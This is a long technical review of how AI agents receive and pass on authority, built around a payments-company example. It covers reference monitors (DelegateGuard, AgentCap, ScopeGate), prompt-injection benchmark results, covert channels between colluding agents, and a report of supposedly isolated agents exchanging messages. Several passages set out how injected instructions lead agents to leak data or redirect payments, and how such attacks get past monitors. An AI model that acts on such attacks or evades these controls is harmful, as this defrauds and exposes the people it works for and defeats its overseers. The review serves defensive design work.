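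Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The project is supposed to produce a practice guide with example implementations.

NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords and keys. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry authorisation through a chain of human and agent calls and narrow it along the way. An agent that has its user's password doesn't need such a chain, because it can act as the user.

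### What agent software does by default

Developers usually build agents on a framework, and its defaults determine what happens when nobody has thought about delegation. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested whether those defaults stop an agent from exceeding the authority it received, even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. They derived eight requirements from this standard, including grants traceable to a human, authority that narrows at every step, tokens that work only for their holder, quick revocation, and decisions made outside the model.

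Dantuluri and Sundi ran a real LangGraph workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation specification of July 2026. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. None of them is presented as an authorisation system, and they leave that work to developers. MCP did better, with short-lived tokens and checks on which server a token is for, but it doesn't narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

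A comparison of nine standards found each necessary feature in at least one of them. Macaroons let a holder narrow a token's permissions, proof-of-possession tokens bind a token to its holder, and token exchange records the chain of delegation. No standard profile combines these features so that each delegation produces a narrower, short-lived token that only its intended holder can use, with enforcement outside the model.

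Deployed systems are less secure than the specifications. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% exposed tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a broker of about 160 lines that combines the missing pieces. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a bearer token. I would not put much weight on these figures.

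The forgeries mostly test a standard hash function, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the testers delegated. The tests used no language model, the code is unpublished, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. The broker can refuse only what a token doesn't cover. If the payments agent's token covers a transfer to a fraudster, the transfer goes through and the agent has still met the standard.

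Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, independently reached a similar conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent sees, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with the values it contains, is allowed. In a demonstration with a mock merchant account, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the attacker's account wasn't on a list the operator had written in advance.

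In another test, a language model playing the attacker learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. It made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all. But an early version of ScopeGate let an amount of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", past the spending limit because the code used a naive comparison.

### DelegateGuard's rules

ScopeGate checks single calls. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor that also controls what agents may hand on. Agents submit every tool call, message, memory write and request to delegate to the monitor, which keeps the grants in its own table. The grants have seven fields:

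$$G=\langle h,p,L,O,S,d,r\rangle$$

In one of their examples, an orchestrator summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to a worker:

| Field | Meaning | Orchestrator | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Holder | Orchestrator | Worker |
| $p$ | Purpose | Contract summary | Formatting within contract summary |
| $L$ | Labels of the data it may move | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
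| $O$ | Permitted operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| $S$ | Sinks, meaning permitted destinations | User, internal | User |
| $d$ | Levels of further delegation allowed | At least 1 | Lower than the orchestrator's |
| $r$ | Whether someone has revoked it | No | No |

When an agent $h_a$ proposes an operation $o_a$ that would move data with labels $L_a$ to a sink $s_a$ for a purpose $p_a$, the monitor permits it only if all of these hold:

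$$h_a=h,\quad p_a\preceq p,\quad o_a\in O,\quad L_a\subseteq L,\quad s_a\in S$$

and neither the grant nor any grant above it has been revoked. The symbol $\preceq$ means that one purpose is the same as another or falls within it.

A holder may create a sub-grant, marked here with primes, only under similar conditions:

$$p'\preceq p,\quad L'\subseteq L,\quad O'\subseteq O,\quad S'\subseteq S,\quad d'<d$$

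The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. Since the depth falls at every step, no chain can go on forever.

Suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. If the worker obeys and proposes the transmission, the monitor blocks it because the address isn't in $S$. If the orchestrator obeys instead and tries to create a worker with access to that address, the monitor rejects the sub-grant before the worker starts.

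Revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it. This matters because agent systems often keep queues of waiting work, so a worker may start after the user has cancelled the task. The monitor would detect that the worker's grant derives from a revoked one and block the action.

These rules guarantee that every permitted transmission traces back to a user's grant. Only a trusted program, the adapter, can create a first grant. Each later grant must meet the sub-grant conditions, so none can be wider than the first. Each transmission must fit an active grant. As with any reference monitor, the guarantee fails if a worker can bypass the monitor, for example by opening its own network connection.

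### How DelegateGuard fared

The benchmark has five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. An attacker plants instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message between agents, and tries to send data outside, widen a grant or use a revoked one. Combining the five workflows, three entry points and three goals gives 45 attacks. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 harmless counterparts, but Tran-Truong and colleagues call this a conformance check. Each attack breaks one of the written rules, so any program that implements the rules correctly will block it.

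In tests with language models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44, which shows why such a program is necessary. Both are small open models, and a stronger one might resist more often, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on whether the model resists.

In a harder test, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged free-form messages, saw why DelegateGuard had refused a request, and could try again. Without DelegateGuard, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 did, and every harmless task still finished. The nine leaks came from the nine attacked runs of code review, where the legitimate destination is a comment that outsiders can read. DelegateGuard stopped every leak in the other four workflows. The 20% leak rate is therefore the share of tested workflows with a public destination, and a company with a larger share should expect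 a higher rate.

Tran-Truong and colleagues then designed 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the attacker's granted authority. For example, a worker might declare that secret data had no labels, or pass the secret to another agent through shared memory. Three attacks succeeded, all through the public code-review comment. The same three succeeded against a static allowlist, which is a fixed list of permitted destinations. Blocking every message that contained the secret prevented all leaks but also stopped four of five legitimate tasks.

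DelegateGuard did beat the allowlist on ten other cases, refusing all ten while the allowlist permitted them. In five, a worker tried to act after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. For a company worried about delegation, these results are a better reason to use DelegateGuard than the leak rates.

In the most worrying result, the adapter included one unnecessary outside address in the first grant for convenience, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor worked correctly but stopped only the 15 attempts to use revoked grants. Several mistakes that made the grant too narrow, such as leaving out the permission to transmit, blocked every legitimate task. Someone would notice that on the first day, whereas an overly broad grant causes no trouble until an attacker finds it.

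### Why a content-blind monitor must let some leaks through

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leaks reflect a limit of a whole class of monitors rather than a bug in their program. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but ignores a message's content and length. If an active grant authorises a sink that outsiders can observe, such a monitor permits arbitrary secret content to leave through that sink in at least one execution.

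The proof is short:

1. Take a harmless message that the monitor permits. Its holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink are $(h,p,o,L,s)$, and outsiders can observe $s$.
2. Replace the contents with a secret and keep $(h,p,o,L,s)$ and the chain of grants the same.
3. The monitor's decision depends only on what stayed the same, so it permits this message too.
4. An outsider who observes $s$ reads the secret.

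Step 2 requires the secret to travel under the same labels as the harmless message. If trusted software always attached accurate labels, many secrets would have a label that the grant doesn't allow, and the monitor could refuse them. DelegateGuard's design does give labelling to trusted connectors, but in the tests with the 26 attacks the monitor relied on labels that the acting agent declared. Even accurate labels wouldn't protect the code-review workflow, because its legitimate job is to post a comment about a vulnerability that is still secret. The monitor has to allow that label at that destination and can't determine how much the comment reveals.

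Likewise, a monitor that checks only that the payments agent is sending a payment instruction to the bank must permit any payee and any amount. To restrict these, it has to read both fields and compare them with something.

### AgentCap's tokens and chains

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, does read some of those fields. It sits between agents and their MCP tools. For every call, the model must declare an intent from a fixed list, such as "pay bill". Ordinary code then checks the call against a policy and, if it passes, signs a token for that call. The token names the agent, action $a$, resource $r$, intent and session, and sets an expiry time $e$ and a limit $b$ on the number of calls. It also records the conditions under which the policy engine issued it. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer.

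An agent may delegate a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows that pair of agent types. With $d$ again standing for the remaining depth, the new token must satisfy:

$$a'=a,\quad r'=r,\quad b'\le b,\quad e'\le e,\quad d'<d$$

DelegateGuard allows a sub-grant with fewer operations or destinations. AgentCap requires the action and resource to stay the same and shrinks only the budget, lifetime and depth. The rule compares each new token with its parent, so it doesn't by itself limit the total across several sub-agents.

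When a worker presents a delegated token, the gateway in front of the tool checks the whole chain:

1. It verifies the delegating agent's signature on the worker's token.
2. It compares the token with a record of the parent's limits from the moment of delegation.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the token, and repeats these checks for each earlier delegation.
4. It verifies the policy engine's signature on the original token.

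The gateway repeats this for every call and never relies on an earlier result.

AgentCap's most distinctive check concerns where an argument came from. A policy can mark the payee as sensitive, and AgentCap then refuses a transfer if the payee appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent read. It accepts a payee that the user named. At the payments company, the account number normally arrives in an invoice, so the company would have to designate another source, such as its supplier records, as trusted, or AgentCap would refuse legitimate payments.

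AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after a refusal. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With these published values, one refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again. An outsider who can provoke one refused call could therefore stop the company's payments, which is much less harmful than theft but not trivial.

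### AgentCap's results, and whether its attackers adapted

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. "Utility" here is the share of user tasks that the agent completes.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility under attack, without and with | Loss of utility with no attack |
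|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The reductions are large, and the drawback on AgentDojo is modest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. AgentCap blocked some legitimate calls because they lacked a required earlier step, combined permissions that the policy keeps apart, or used an argument without trusted support.

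Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. The first targeted only what the agent wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls can't stop. The second changed an argument that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, and the third brought in a sensitive value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy from the descriptions of the tools and tasks and froze it before the evaluation, which rules out adjusting the policy to fit the attacks. But the attacks were fixed as well, and the paper reports no tests with an attacker who had studied the policy. Such an attacker would look for the unmarked arguments and unlabelled fields that some of the GPT-4o attacks got through without targeting them. AgentCap enforced the same boundary for both models, so the 0% for GPT-5.4 doesn't show that these gaps are absent. GPT-5.4 probably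 proposed fewer of the calls that would have got through.

Muruaga's evaluation of a related system, the Agentic Principal Chain, excluded the model's own resistance by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the model had obeyed at once. The success rate of data theft on AgentDojo fell from between 75% and 100% to zero, that of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. Utility was 8.6 and 13.9 points lower in the two settings tested. The method is a fairer test of a defence meant to work without the model's help, but it used a fixed list of attacker calls rather than an attacker who searches for gaps.

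AgentCap's headline figures also provide little evidence about delegation. The relevant evidence comes from small controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Each attempt broke a written rule, as did the 45 violations that DelegateGuard blocked. In every evaluation here, the people who built the defence also tested it.

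### What a delegation depth of zero forbids

The obvious way to make a power non-delegable in DelegateGuard is to give the payments agent a grant with $d=0$. The monitor then refuses every sub-grant the agent tries to create, whether the cause is a mistake, a hidden instruction or the agent's own plan. If the adapter gave nobody else a grant to pay, no other agent will have one. This guarantee holds however capable or persuasive the attacker is, as long as the monitor works and nobody can bypass it.

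But $d$ appears only in the conditions for creating sub-grants, not in those for permitting an action. Two grants that differ only in $d$ therefore authorise the same actions, and an agent with $d=0$ can do everything for the invoice reader that it could with $d=5$.

If the payments agent proposes a transfer because the reader told it to, the monitor checks that the payments agent holds the grant, that the purpose, operation, labels and destination fit, and that the grant is active. All of this is true, so the monitor permits the payment. DelegateGuard records which channel influenced an action, such as a message from another agent, but only for later audit, so the record doesn't affect the monitor's decision.

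AgentCap's depth limit works the same way. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao stress that a message from one agent to another gives the recipient no authority, since the recipient still needs its own token to act on it. That is a good defence when the recipient has little power, but the payments agent can get the token it needs, which is why an attacker would write to it. The check on where the payee came from may stop some of these requests, but it is separate from the depth limit and would work the same at any depth.

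A depth of zero could even make relayed commands more common, because a sub-agent that can't get its own grant can finish its work only by asking the payments agent to act for it.

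## Can the holder be stopped from acting at someone else's command?

A sub-agent that can't get a grant of its own can still ask the payments agent to act for it. A short argument shows why access rules alone don't prevent this:

1. The payments agent can use its permission to release transfers.
2. The invoice reader can get messages to the payments agent.
3. Nothing constrains how the payments agent responds to those messages.

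So the invoice reader can have authority over transfers without any permission at the bank. This won't necessarily happen, since the reader has no authority if the payments agent ignores it. But a company that wants to guarantee that it can't happen has to make relaying impossible, which means making one of the premises false. It can't take away the payments agent's permission to pay, because then nobody would pay the suppliers. It therefore has to block the reader's messages to the agent or control how the agent responds to them.

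### The argument in the capability literature

Miller and Shapiro make this argument in *Paradigm Regained*, using a version of the password-file example in which Alice acts as Bob's proxy by sending him copies of the text.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) addresses the premise about messages. Critics had claimed that capability systems can't stop rights from spreading, because any two programs that can exchange tokens can share their rights. The paper replies that a designer can withhold the means of communication. In the systems it describes, Alice can send Bob a message only if she has a capability for Bob, so a designer who distrusts Bob doesn't give her one.

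Programs can also exchange data without being able to exchange tokens. Boebert argued in 1984 that a capability system couldn't stop secrets from flowing from a high security level to a low one. In his example, a low-level program has a token for writing to low-level memory and stores it there. A high-level program, which may read low-level memory, picks up the token and uses it to write secrets to that memory. Miller and colleagues point out that this attack fails if the operating system treats moving a token as a different operation from moving data, as nearly all capability systems do. The designer can then let data cross between the levels but not tokens.

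At the payments company, this separation would stop the payments agent from passing its token to the invoice reader, even if the two exchanged messages. It wouldn't stop the payments agent from acting on the invoice reader's instructions, because an instruction such as "pay €12,000 to this account" is data, which the two can still exchange.

Capability systems even rely on relaying to revoke access. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a program called Carol, but may later change her mind. She gives Bob a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages to Carol until Alice tells it to stop. Bob never gets permission to use Carol directly, so a security officer who listed everyone with that permission would miss him, as Miller and Shapiro note. A system that made relaying impossible everywhere would lose this way of revoking access.

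### Cutting off the messages

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run an untrusted program and be sure that it leaked nothing to the program's owner. The payments company similarly wants to be sure that its untrusted program, the invoice reader, can't get a command to the payments agent.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as sending a message or writing to a file that the owner can read. Others use features that nobody intended for communication. Many systems, for example, won't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A confined program can open or close a file it may read, and an accomplice can tell whether the file is open by trying to write to it. Each attempt reveals one bit, and with two more files as clocks, the confined program can send the accomplice a steady stream of bits.

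A program can also signal to the accomplice by varying how much it computes and reads from disk, which changes how fast the machine runs. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get a message through as long as the program has any effect on the machine's speed. Lampson called routes like this covert channels.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical, because even routine memory management involves a call to the operating system. He proposed instead that the operating system control the program's effect on each channel, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. That requires a list of all the channels, and he thought there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Customers who found full enforcement too expensive could settle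 for a limit on how much each channel carried.

Such a limit protects large secrets much better than it prevents commands. Suppose the company has 400 suppliers and the amount is a whole number of euros up to 50,000. The number of bits in a complete order is then about

$$\log_2 400+\log_2 50{,}000\approx 24.3$$

Even a channel that carries one bit per second can deliver this in under half a minute, whereas a one-gigabyte customer database would take more than 250 years. If the two agents have agreed on the order in advance, a single bit is enough to signal when to carry it out.

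However, a covert channel works only if the receiver decodes the signal. An honest payments agent won't decode messages hidden in disk timings, and a prompt injection reaches it as ordinary text, without needing a covert channel. Covert channels therefore matter mainly when the payments agent is already willing to cooperate with the sender.

The channel that the company leaves open on purpose is a more pressing problem. Lampson's example was the bill for running the program, which the program's owner has to see. He estimated that a bill in a restricted format might carry only a few bits or tens of bits. The company could likewise accept only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount from the reader, each in a fixed field. This would keep out paragraphs of persuasive text, but the 25 bits of an order would still fit, because the reader's job is to supply them.

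### What the proofs of isolation cover

Mathematical proofs can settle part of the question. Miller and colleagues cite Shapiro and Weber (2000), who proved for the research operating system EROS that a capability-based system can confine a program if the system controls the movement of data separately from the movement of tokens. The proof concerns a model of the system and doesn't cover covert channels.

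The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, apply to the code itself. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that a correctly configured kernel lets no information pass between parts of the system that the policy keeps apart, even through storage that the kernel manages. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, and it does not cover timing channels. Where the policy allows a channel, as it must between the invoice reader and the payments agent, the proof does not limit what the sender can request.

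A proved kernel also helps only if the rest of the system is set up correctly. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages.

The company can't isolate some components. Miller and Shapiro compare confinement with buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. You can safely enter your financial data, because you can see that no wires come out of the box. The same reasoning works for a program you start yourself, with only the connections you choose. It fails for a service already running elsewhere, because you can't know what it is connected to. The company can start its own invoice reader in a sealed environment, but it can't do this with the supplier's agent.

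### Controlling how the holder responds

If the messages have to get through, the company can try to fix in advance what the payments agent does with them. Miller and Shapiro show how this works for very small programs. Their data diode is a few lines of code that let one program send whole numbers to another but get nothing back. Anyone who reads the code can see that the diode can't leak, although it looks like a possible leak on a map of permissions because both programs have access to it.

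Engineers can sometimes prove similar properties of larger conventional programs. The bank would also need to know that the payments company is running the program whose properties were proved. It can check this through remote attestation, in which the processor computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. The bank then compares the hash with that of the approved version.

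Checking a program's hash identifies the program without showing what it will do. That may be enough for a small program with a proof, but knowing which language model is running leaves much of its behaviour unknown. The bank could check the hashes of the model's weights and harness, and both would be the same before and after the model read a malicious invoice that changed its behaviour, because the hashes don't cover input.

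A model that has the permission can still misuse it. In *Confused deputy* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, the programmer Douglas Crockford proposed as a general principle that you can always compromise your own security. His example was a deputy that gives its private key to an attacker who asks for it. He added that a capability system can't prevent this by itself, though it makes the problem easier to reason about.

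The company must also choose the right property to prove. A forwarder can be proved correct and still obey every command, because it is designed to do so. A more useful property would be "releases a transfer only if the supplier record, the order and the invoice agree". Ordinary code can satisfy that rule, and the reader could then cause only transfers that meet it. But in this design, the code has the permission, and the model is just another component that sends it messages.

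### Measuring how far away the key is

Keeping the key in hardware left another problem: the bank can't tell whether an answer to its challenge came directly from that hardware or through the invoice reader. Timing can sometimes reveal the difference, because no signal travels faster than light. Brands and Chaum introduced distance-bounding protocols in 1993 to make use of this. The verifier sends a challenge, measures the time $t$ until the reply arrives, and calculates the greatest possible distance to whatever replied:

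$$d\le\frac{c\,(t-t_p)}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $t_p$ is the time that the device needs to work out its reply. To show that the device is within 10 metres, the reply must arrive within about 67 nanoseconds, plus $t_p$. If an attacker's device computes faster than the verifier assumed, the attacker can use the time saved to cover extra distance:

| Time saved | Extra distance |
|---|---|
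| 1 microsecond | 150 metres |
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres |
| 100 milliseconds | 15,000 kilometres |

A language model often needs more than 100 milliseconds to reply, so the bank could learn almost nothing about the model's location by timing its replies. Delays on an ordinary internet connection can also vary by several milliseconds, which is far too much for distance bounding. The method therefore needs simple, dedicated hardware and a direct link, like the radio link between a door and an access card.

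It also has to deal with a holder who cheats. In "terrorist fraud", the rightful holder is far away and helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass the test, without giving the accomplice the key. The protocol that Hancke and Kuhn published in 2005 shows how this can happen:

1. The holder and the verifier exchange random numbers. Each combines these with a secret key that they share, and both arrive at the same two lists of bits.
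2. In each timed round, the verifier sends a 0 or a 1, and the holder immediately replies with the next bit from the corresponding list.
3. The verifier checks that every bit was right and arrived in time.

A dishonest holder can send both lists to the accomplice before the timed rounds begin. The accomplice then answers instantly from close by. The lists work only for this session and don't reveal the key, so the holder risks very little.

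Later designs make this help riskier for the holder. They derive the second list by combining the first with the key, so anyone who has both lists can calculate the key. Like the deterrents that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed, this works better on people than on AI agents. Hardware that computes the lists itself and never releases them is a better solution. If that hardware has no flaw, a distant holder has nothing to give the accomplice.

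Together, such hardware and distance bounding can stop a remote component from posing as the payments agent, but they can't stop the agent from acting on a relayed command. Distance bounding checks that the key is nearby, but the decision to pay could come from a model on another continent. For example, the invoice reader can send "pay €12,000 to this account" an hour before the timed rounds begin, and the payments agent's hardware, sitting beside the bank's, will still answer every challenge on time.

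### Lending to strangers

The relaying argument shows only that a holder could act for someone else, but two working systems let people lend their accounts and keys this way, even to strangers.

*DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) does this for ordinary online accounts. The owner gives an enclave the account's password and rules about what a borrower may do. The borrower connects to the enclave, which logs in to the service and passes on only what the rules allow. The borrower never sees the password, and the service doesn't need to cooperate. Matetic and colleagues implemented this for email, websites, card payments and PayPal. With DelegaTEE, the owner can share access even if the service has decided that only the owner should have it.

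Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, applied a similar idea to cryptocurrency and built a working prototype. Anyone with an account's private key controls the account, and the security of many applications depends on a single person or organisation controlling each account. In Liquefaction, trusted hardware holds the key and lets different people use it under different conditions. Owners can rent out an account, share it or pool it with others, and borrowers can lend what they have borrowed to others.

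Control over an account can change hands without leaving a direct trace on the blockchain. This undermines tokens that are supposed to be non-transferable, such as a membership that must stay in one account, because someone else can gain control of the token without moving it.

Without such hardware, the lender of an account has to trust the borrower not to empty it, and the borrower has to trust the lender not to interfere. The hardware enforces the terms on both of them. Isolated hardware can therefore help people lend a key as well as prevent them from copying it, depending on who writes the rules it enforces.

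### Proving that a key is free

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that would expose keys lent out in this way. An ordinary signature shows that someone can sign with the key, perhaps only on conditions that an enclave sets, whereas a proof of complete knowledge shows that they can use the key without restriction. The paper presents one version that uses enclaves and another that uses chips built for mining cryptocurrency. It proves both secure and describes a prototype that supports both.

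According to *DAO Decentralization* (2023), the proof shows that an eavesdropper has seen, or could have seen, the whole key. An enclave that lends out a key can uphold its guarantees to borrowers only if the key never leaks, so a correctly built one will never produce this proof. An application can therefore require the proof and reject any account that can't supply it.

The test makes lending less attractive by taking away the borrower's guarantee. For example, someone who buys a vote can't be sure that the seller won't vote differently at the last minute if the seller has unrestricted use of the key. But the test doesn't stop the seller from signing whatever a friend asks for, or from giving the friend a copy of the key. It wouldn't help the payments company much either, since the invoice reader only needs the payments agent to pay one invoice and doesn't need any guarantee from it.

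A key locked in hardware also can't pass the test for complete knowledge, because a key passes only if somebody could have copied it. The company therefore has to choose between passing the test and locking up the key. For a payments agent, it should probably lock up the key and write the hardware's rules itself. It then doesn't need proof that nobody else has set conditions on the key's use.

### Should anyone block delegation at all?

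Since relaying is so hard to stop, some security engineers think that designers shouldn't forbid delegation. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a 2026 guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Karp argues that bans make systems less secure. He gives the example of someone who may query and update a database but may not delegate that access. They want to run a query with a program that they only half trust. The safe approach would be to give the program permission only to query. Because the ban rules this out, they might give the program their own credential, which would also let it make updates in their name.

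The two workarounds from the SPKI debate, sharing a credential and proxying requests, also appear in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues that Karp edited for the same foundation. With either one, the audit trail no longer shows who was responsible. According to the draft, only the most restrictive environments can prevent them.

In *Access control use cases*, a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2025) recalls that Hewlett-Packard's employee handbook made it a firing offence to share a login password with anyone outside the IT department. Virtually all managers shared theirs with their assistants anyway, because they couldn't get their work done otherwise.

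In that discussion, Jonathan Shapiro objected that a company can prevent password sharing by requiring a physical login device, since two people can't hold the same device at once. He thought proxying was a more realistic threat because it is easy to automate and harder to detect. Karp agreed, but said that most people don't know how to set up a proxy. Setting one up is much easier for an AI agent that can write code, and a payments agent that receives messages can act as a proxy without any setup.

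Karp would replace the ban with a request not to delegate. Anyone who needs to break the rule would give a reason, and the system would record it. This seems sensible for people, who mostly want to follow the rules and have a job to lose, but it is less convincing for AI agents. An agent that would ignore a ban has no more reason to honour a request, and Bucci and colleagues themselves expect agents to ignore restrictions on delegation. They also write that responsibility tracking loses nearly all its benefit when nobody can punish the agent.

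Records of who delegated to whom also come too late for some acts. Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, argue that controls which react to misuse work well only if the system has first limited attackers to damage that someone can repair. Their example is a wiki, which can risk letting strangers edit its pages because they can read the page history but not change it, so anyone can undo vandalism. The damage from paying a fraudster, publishing a secret or opening the wrong valve often cannot be repaired.

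This is a good reason to ban delegation of a few irreversible acts and allow it for most other work. The company might reserve just one power for a single holder, that of sending money to an account the company has never paid before. Such payments are rare enough that the holder is unlikely to become a bottleneck. It would also be worthwhile to make this small part of the system one of the draft's "most restrictive environments".

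To address this too, Karp suggests in the foundation's draft an Agent Policy Enforcer, a program without any AI that keeps all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the extreme version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests.

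## Can the point of action refuse whatever the holder has not authorised?

Karp's enforcer would keep all the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf. David McFadzean makes a stronger claim about a component in the same position. In *Sovereign Actuation Non-Delegability Under Adversarial Pressure* (December 2025), he argues that a protocol can keep the power to act in a single gate, which he calls the kernel, even while a more capable outside system tries to take over that power. The kernel lets through only orders that it has rebuilt for itself.

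The paper is number VI.4 in a series from the Axionic Agency Lab. According to Morningstar (2025), in *Axionic Agency Lab*, the group began by asking when a self-modifying system counts as an agent at all. Morningstar is an AI agent that describes itself as an engineer at a company called Archetech. It read 68 of the lab's papers in about three days and published summaries. In *Axionic Papers* (2026), it calls these summaries working notes and refers readers to the lab for the authoritative version.

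### What P2′ forbids

A component can hand over control while seeming to decide for itself. Morningstar (2026), in *Axionic Agency VI.4 — Sovereign Actuation Non-Delegability Under Adversarial Pressure*, lists four ways this can happen. The component might copy an outside policy and execute it, forward an instruction that someone else has already signed, schedule the steps of an outside plan, or expand a compressed recommendation into full orders. Testing whether the component "really chose" doesn't help, because a capable optimiser can pass any such test while something else controls it.

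McFadzean therefore looks only at what happens in front of the actuator. An object or process has actuation authority if it can cause execution without the gate first rebuilding and authorising the act. His invariant, P2′, requires every executed act to be causally attributable to an authorisation process inside the gate, and forbids outside processes from supplying actuation authority, directly or indirectly. Outside processes may still compute, advise and recommend.

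This is much narrower than authority in Miller's sense, which includes every effect that a component can bring about through others. Suppose the invoice reader sends "pay €12,000 to this account", and the gate parses the message, rebuilds it and approves it. The reader has authority over the bank account by Miller's definition, but no actuation authority by McFadzean's, because the gate authorised the payment. The word "indirectly" in P2′ can't cover this case, because the invariant would then forbid advice, which it explicitly allows. So P2′ blocks the ready-made order but doesn't prevent relayed commands, and McFadzean accepts that a gate could satisfy it while approving everything it receives.

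The design also makes sense only if the language model is outside the kernel. Morningstar, in *Axionic Agency FAQ*, describes the "sovereign kernel" as a constraint on how an agent may model and change itself, and denies that it is a protected module, but the kernel in the VI papers is a piece of software in front of an actuator. If the payments agent's model is inside that software, the gate no longer meets Anderson's requirements. If the model is outside, its orders are only proposals, like the supplier's. The power to pay then belongs to the gate, and the payments agent has no actuation authority to hand on.

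### Proving where an order came from

P2′ builds on an earlier invariant, P5, from paper VI.3. As Morningstar (2026), in *Axionic Agency VI.3 — Verifiable Kernel Integrity via Inadmissibility*, explains, P5 requires every act to have a verifiable history that leads back to an admissible process in the gate. (The FAQ uses the label P5 for something else, a requirement that an agent treat its own choices as contingent.) At the payments company, the mechanism would have four steps:

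1. Commit. The gate computes a hash of the order, which fixes its contents.
2. Anchor. The gate ties that commitment to the present occasion, using a fresh nonce and a counter that only goes up.
3. Reveal. When the transfer is due, the gate discloses the order behind the commitment.
4. Verify. Ordinary code in front of the actuator checks that the order, the commitment and the anchor match.

For an order $a$, a nonce $n$ and a counter value $k$, a simple commitment would be $C=H(a,n,k)$, where $H$ is the hash function and the gate signs $C$. A replayed order fails because its counter value is out of date, and a history invented after the event fails because no earlier commitment matches it. Both checks assume that nobody has stolen the gate's signing key.

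If verification fails, the actuator does nothing. McFadzean contrasts this with penalties, which an optimiser can weigh against the reward for breaking a rule. Morningstar (2025), in *A Note on Verifiable Kernel Integrity*, compares the approach to memory safety in programming languages, which removes a whole category of errors without making programs correct.

Under P5 alone, the gate could sign a sealed instruction from the supplier's agent, and the resulting payment would still have a perfect history. P2′ prevents this by requiring the gate to rebuild the instruction before signing it.

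### One order through the gate

Suppose the supplier's agent writes a finished order in the bank's format, for €12,000 against invoice 8841, and the payments agent forwards it unread.

1. The gate copies the order into memory that no other component can change, and treats the copy as untrusted data.
2. It parses the copy into an account number, an amount, a currency and an invoice number. If a field is missing, repeated or unknown, it rejects the order.
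3. It writes a new order from the parsed values, in its own fixed format, and discards the original.
4. It applies the company's rules to the new order. The account must match the supplier record, a purchase order must exist for the amount, and the day's total must stay within €50,000.
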